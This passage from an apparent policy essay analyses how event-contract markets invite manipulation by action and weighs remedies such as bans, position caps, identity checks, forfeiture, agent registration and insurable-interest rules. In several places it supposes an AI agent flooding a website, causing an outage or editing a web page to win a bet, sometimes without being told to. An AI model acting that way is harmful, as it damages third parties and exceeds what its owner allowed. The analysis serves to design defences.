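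The bill relies mainly on cutting off money. It would add these bets to the law that requires banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites. That would keep many casual No buyers away and so reduce *q*, though it would not stop transfers between crypto wallets. The bill would have much less effect on *F*. The attorney general could ask a court to order a bettor to stop, but that would not deter someone already prepared to attack a power grid, and the criminal laws the bill amends mainly target gambling businesses.

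On registered exchanges, the bill would also ban contracts on any index, measure or data "related" to an event it covers. This would probably apply to the contract on oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which the CFTC's settlement test misses. Read literally, though, it could also threaten oil futures, which are among the most useful hedges against a war.

### Britain, France and Singapore

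Britain treats most event contracts as bets. The Gambling Act 2005 stops licensed bookmakers from taking bets on the National Lottery, but it has no similar rule for wars or deaths. The Act instead makes it a crime to cheat at gambling, which includes interfering with the event people are betting on. The maximum sentence is two years. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that cheating does not require dishonesty, so a British prosecutor might have less to prove than the CFTC does under its manipulation rule. The owner of an agent that caused an outage without being told to would probably still escape conviction, because cheating normally has to be deliberate. The regulator can also void a bet it considers substantially unfair, which takes away the winnings without a criminal trial.

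Apart from poker, France allows commercial online betting only on sports and horse races, so platforms cannot lawfully offer contracts there on wars or the weather. Polymarket blocked French users from trading after the gambling regulator began examining it in November 2024. Yet in April 2026 someone apparently tampered with a sensor at a Paris airport to win a Polymarket bet. That person may have traded from abroad or found a way around the block. Either way, a national ban did not protect equipment in France from people betting on an international platform.

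Singapore punishes bettors as well as platforms. Anyone who gambles with an unlicensed operator faces up to six months in prison and a fine of up to S$10,000, and in January 2025 the country blocked access to Polymarket. This approach comes closest to a ban on trading. It should discourage casual traders far more than Murphy's injunctions would, but an attacker who bets from another country could still target something in Singapore.

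### Refusing contracts one at a time

Case-by-case review also sets *q* to zero, but only after an attacker may have had up to 100 days to buy. The review also depends on staff noticing the right contract. Exchanges listed more than 8,000 contracts in May 2026, according to *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, or about 400 per working day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 67 staff hours a day. Software could screen out most of the sports contracts, but it would have trouble recognizing a neutrally worded contract whose outcome one person could decide.

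Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that leaving contracts listed by default, as the June proposal did, would make it harder for a future commission to change course. This is a serious problem for a contract that runs for years, such as one on whether a ruler will die before 2030, but it matters less for contracts that expire within weeks, because each new listing gives the commission another chance to open a review.

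A platform can refuse a contract at once, without findings or a lawsuit, as Kalshi does with contracts on war and death. Novig, a smaller exchange, lists only sports. Grigera Naón reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called contracts on conflicts a "complicated question" and defended them as a source of information. A platform that refuses a contract can lose traders, and their fees, to competitors. A legal ban on all registered exchanges would keep them from losing those traders to each other, but not to offshore platforms.

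### Small bets, real names and lost winnings

Other remedies leave a contract on sale but make an attack less profitable. A cap on each trader's position limits *q* directly. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university project that has let people bet on elections since 1988, limits each trader's account to $500. In its June proposal, the CFTC includes research on those markets among its evidence that prediction markets can beat polls, so people evidently forecast elections well for small stakes. It is less certain that they would put as much effort into obscure questions about outages.

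If nobody could hold more than 1,000 contracts, the cheap attack described above would gain $800 from trading and lose $14,200 overall. But an attacker with 19 accounts could break even, and an agent can run 19 accounts as easily as one. A cap therefore works only if the exchange knows that each account belongs to a different person.

The CFTC's new data rule should help. The announcement, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), describes special reporting arrangements for certain event contracts whose traders put up the full stake in advance. Tupikova explains that from January 29, 2027, exchanges must collect identity data on their traders and report under the system used for futures. Identity data raises *F* because investigators can compare winners with suspects. If it raised the chance of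 punishment from 1 in 400 to 1 in 100, the expected penalty in the example would rise from $5,000 to $20,000.

Identity checks would do little against a foreign attacker who doesn't fear American courts, or one who trades through stolen or rented accounts. They could also make it easier for an exchange to defend a dangerous contract. In June the CFTC said it would count strong surveillance and customer identification in a contract's favor, but identifying the people who bet on a killing doesn't undo the harm.

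Forfeiture would take the winnings from anyone who contributed to the event. Life insurance already works this way. In 1886 the US Supreme Court said it would be "a reproach to the jurisprudence of the country" to let a killer collect on the victim's policy. An exchange could hold large winnings for 60 days and refund the losing side if it found that a winner had helped cause the event. The exchange would not need to prove intent, so the rule would apply to the owner of an agent that flooded a website with traffic without being told to.

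In the formula, forfeiture lowers the chance of being paid. If the exchange caught half of all attackers before paying them, a 90% chance of success would give only a 45% chance of collecting. The table shows the effect on the cheap attack:

| Rule | Term that changes | Contracts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18,750 |
| Identity checks | *F* rises from $5,000 to $20,000 | 37,500 |
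| Forfeiture in half of cases | *r* falls from 90% to 45% in effect | About 42,900 |
| Both | *F* and *r* | About 85,700 |

With a cap of 1,000 contracts as well, the attacker would need 86 accounts. The rules work better together because investigators need names to find the winner who caused the event, and each extra account is another chance for the attacker to be discovered.

An attacker could try to avoid forfeiture by selling the contracts for 95 cents during the outage, so the hold would have to cover large profits from sales too. The attacker could also have a friend place the bet. Losing traders might invent evidence against a winner in the hope of a refund.

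Registering AI agents would affect *F* differently. An exchange could require customers to declare any agent that trades for them and to accept liability for whatever it does, intended or not. Owners would then have a reason to limit their agents' tools and instructions. The European Union has a partial precedent. Since 2018, trading firms there have had to notify regulators of their trading algorithms and be able to cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once. The CFTC proposed registering some algorithmic traders in 2015 but dropped the idea in 2020.

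Someone planning an attack would not register their agent, and an exchange would struggle to identify an agent that places only two orders a day. Registration would therefore do most to prevent manipulation that an agent carries out without being told to, because honest owners would comply and laws that depend on intent are weakest in these cases. But few owners could pay if an agent with $1,000 caused $5 million in damage, so the exchange might also have to require insurance.

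### Why the law stopped strangers from insuring lives

Gambling on strangers' lives led Parliament to require an insurable interest. In 1765 speculators reportedly bet on how many of some 800 German refugees, stranded without food or shelter, would die within a week. The Life Assurance Act 1774, whose preamble complained of "a mischievous kind of gaming", banned insurance on lives "or any other event" in which the person who would benefit had no interest. It also required policies to name that person and limited the payout to the value of the interest. The act left insurance on ships and goods to other laws.

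The act covered more than deaths because it also applied to other events. In 1778 an English court used it to refuse to enforce what was effectively an event contract, a policy on whether the Chevalier d'Éon, a French diplomat, was a man or a woman.

An insurable interest works by adding the buyer's own loss to the costs of causing the event. If the event would cost the buyer *L*, causing it pays on average only if

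*q*(*r* − *p*) > *c* + *F* + *rL*

The hotel described earlier would lose $200,000 in a war and holds 200,000 contracts bought at 10 cents each. If it tried to start a war and had a 90% chance of succeeding, it would gain an average of $160,000 from trading and lose an average of $180,000 in business. It would lose $20,000 on average even if starting the war were free and nobody could punish it. The same is true of any holder whose payout is no larger than its loss, so the 1774 limit on payouts matters as much as the rule about who may buy.

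American courts adopted the same principle. In 1911 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that insuring a stranger's life gives the buyer "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". But the same opinion allowed policyholders to sell their life policies to investors, as mentioned earlier, which gives the investors that interest. An exchange would face this problem constantly, because event contracts are made to be resold. A hotel with a genuine interest could sell its contracts to an attacker the next day unless the rule covered resale.

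The insurable interest doctrine has not ended killings for insurance money. In 1952 Earle Dennison, an Alabama nurse, poisoned her two-year-old niece after buying policies on the child's life, and the state executed her the following year. The child's father sued the insurers, arguing that they should never have sold Dennison the policies because she had no insurable interest. The jury awarded him $75,000, and in *Liberty National Life Insurance Co. v. Weldon* (1957) the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the award. It rejected the argument that only Dennison's crime, and not the policies, had caused the death.

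Buyers can also fake an insurable interest. Between 1999 and 2005, two elderly women in Los Angeles befriended homeless men, insured the men's lives by posing as their relatives or partners, and killed two of them in staged hit-and-run accidents, collecting more than $2 million. Many killers do not need to lie. A husband, for example, can insure his wife even if he wants her dead, because the law presumes that he would suffer from her death. In the formula, the law assumes that *L* is large, but for him it may be close to zero.

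Insurable interest might work better for event contracts than it does for life insurance, at least where exchanges have the staff to check it, because a business's loss is easier to verify than a husband's grief. A hotel can show its bookings, and a farmer, in an example from Richard Daynard of Northeastern University, can show what a flood would do to the crop.

The Alabama case also suggests a remedy that needs no new regulator. If courts held exchanges liable for listing a contract that foreseeably paid someone to do harm, exchanges would have to weigh the fees from it against the damages they might owe. A court might not extend the case that far, because Dennison's insurers sold policies directly to a woman with no insurable interest in the child's life, while an exchange matches thousands of strangers and may not know that any of them could affect the event. An exchange that had ignored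 warnings about a contract would have a much weaker defense.

### What the doctrine would do to forecasts

In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, law professors Macey and Enriques would apply the doctrine to contracts rather than buyers. They think manipulation by trading usually defeats itself, and that ordinary fraud law can deal with manipulation by lying. They are concerned about manipulation by action, in which a trader influences the event itself. They would keep contracts that invite this kind of manipulation off the market but let people trade on lawfully obtained information.

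The CFTC could apply this test to outages and AI incidents without deciding whether they resemble terrorism, because the test depends on who can affect the outcome. It would also exclude more contracts as agents improved, since telling an agent to attack a server counts as the trader's own conduct. But it is hard to decide when traders can "materially influence" an event, because people can influence almost any event to some degree. A regulator who applied the test too broadly could refuse a contract on a company's sales because its employees can trade.

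Refusing contracts in this way would do little harm to hedgers at present, if the two professors are right that thin markets have kept businesses from hedging with event contracts. It would also preserve the information from the remaining contracts. Applying the doctrine to each buyer would still allow hedging but make the markets' forecasts unreliable.

Suppose five traders put the chance of a war at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and each is willing to trade 100,000 contracts. In an open market, those with high estimates buy from those with low ones, and the price settles near 6 cents. Now suppose that only a hotel needing 100,000 contracts may buy Yes. The trader with the 2% estimate can sell the hotel all of them, but must charge less than 4 cents to keep the next trader from competing for the sale. The price ends up between 2 and 4 cents, lower than four of the five traders think it should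 be. Someone who noticed troops gathering at the border could not push the price up, because they could not buy.

Futures law offers a compromise. The CFTC limits how much speculators can hold in some commodities but exempts businesses hedging a real risk. An exchange could likewise let anyone hold a small position in an outage contract, and let a business that proved how much it could lose in an outage buy enough to cover that loss. Speculators would keep the price informative, but none could win enough to pay for an attack without using many accounts. Checking a business's proof might be too expensive, though, for a shop that wanted $25,000 of cover.

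### Totals, and forecasts without bets

A rule that allowed only contracts on totals would limit how much an attacker could change the payout. For example, a contract might pay one cent for every four hours of downtime across the 20 largest cloud services in a year, up to $1. An attacker who held 18,750 contracts and caused a four-hour outage would gain less than $190. But the contract would be nearly useless to an online shop that depended on one of those services. To recover $25,000 from a four-hour outage, the shop would need 2.5 million contracts, which might cost more than $1 million. The contract would be much more useful to an insurer with customers on all 20 services.

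Forecasting without bets removes *q* altogether. From 2010, American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market on a classified network, where analysts traded with points instead of money. In a 2018 study, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found its forecasts more accurate than the probabilities that readers inferred from the agencies' written reports. A closed market also avoids the problem of leaks, because people with secret information can use it without telling the public.

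For the same reason, its forecasts do not help a hotel or an aid agency. A public forecasting site can publish its estimates, but someone has to pay for them, while a market covers its costs through fees. Prizes for accuracy attract good forecasters, but they also give each forecaster a small stake in being right. A $200 prize would not tempt anyone to start a fire, though it might be enough for an AI agent to edit a web page.
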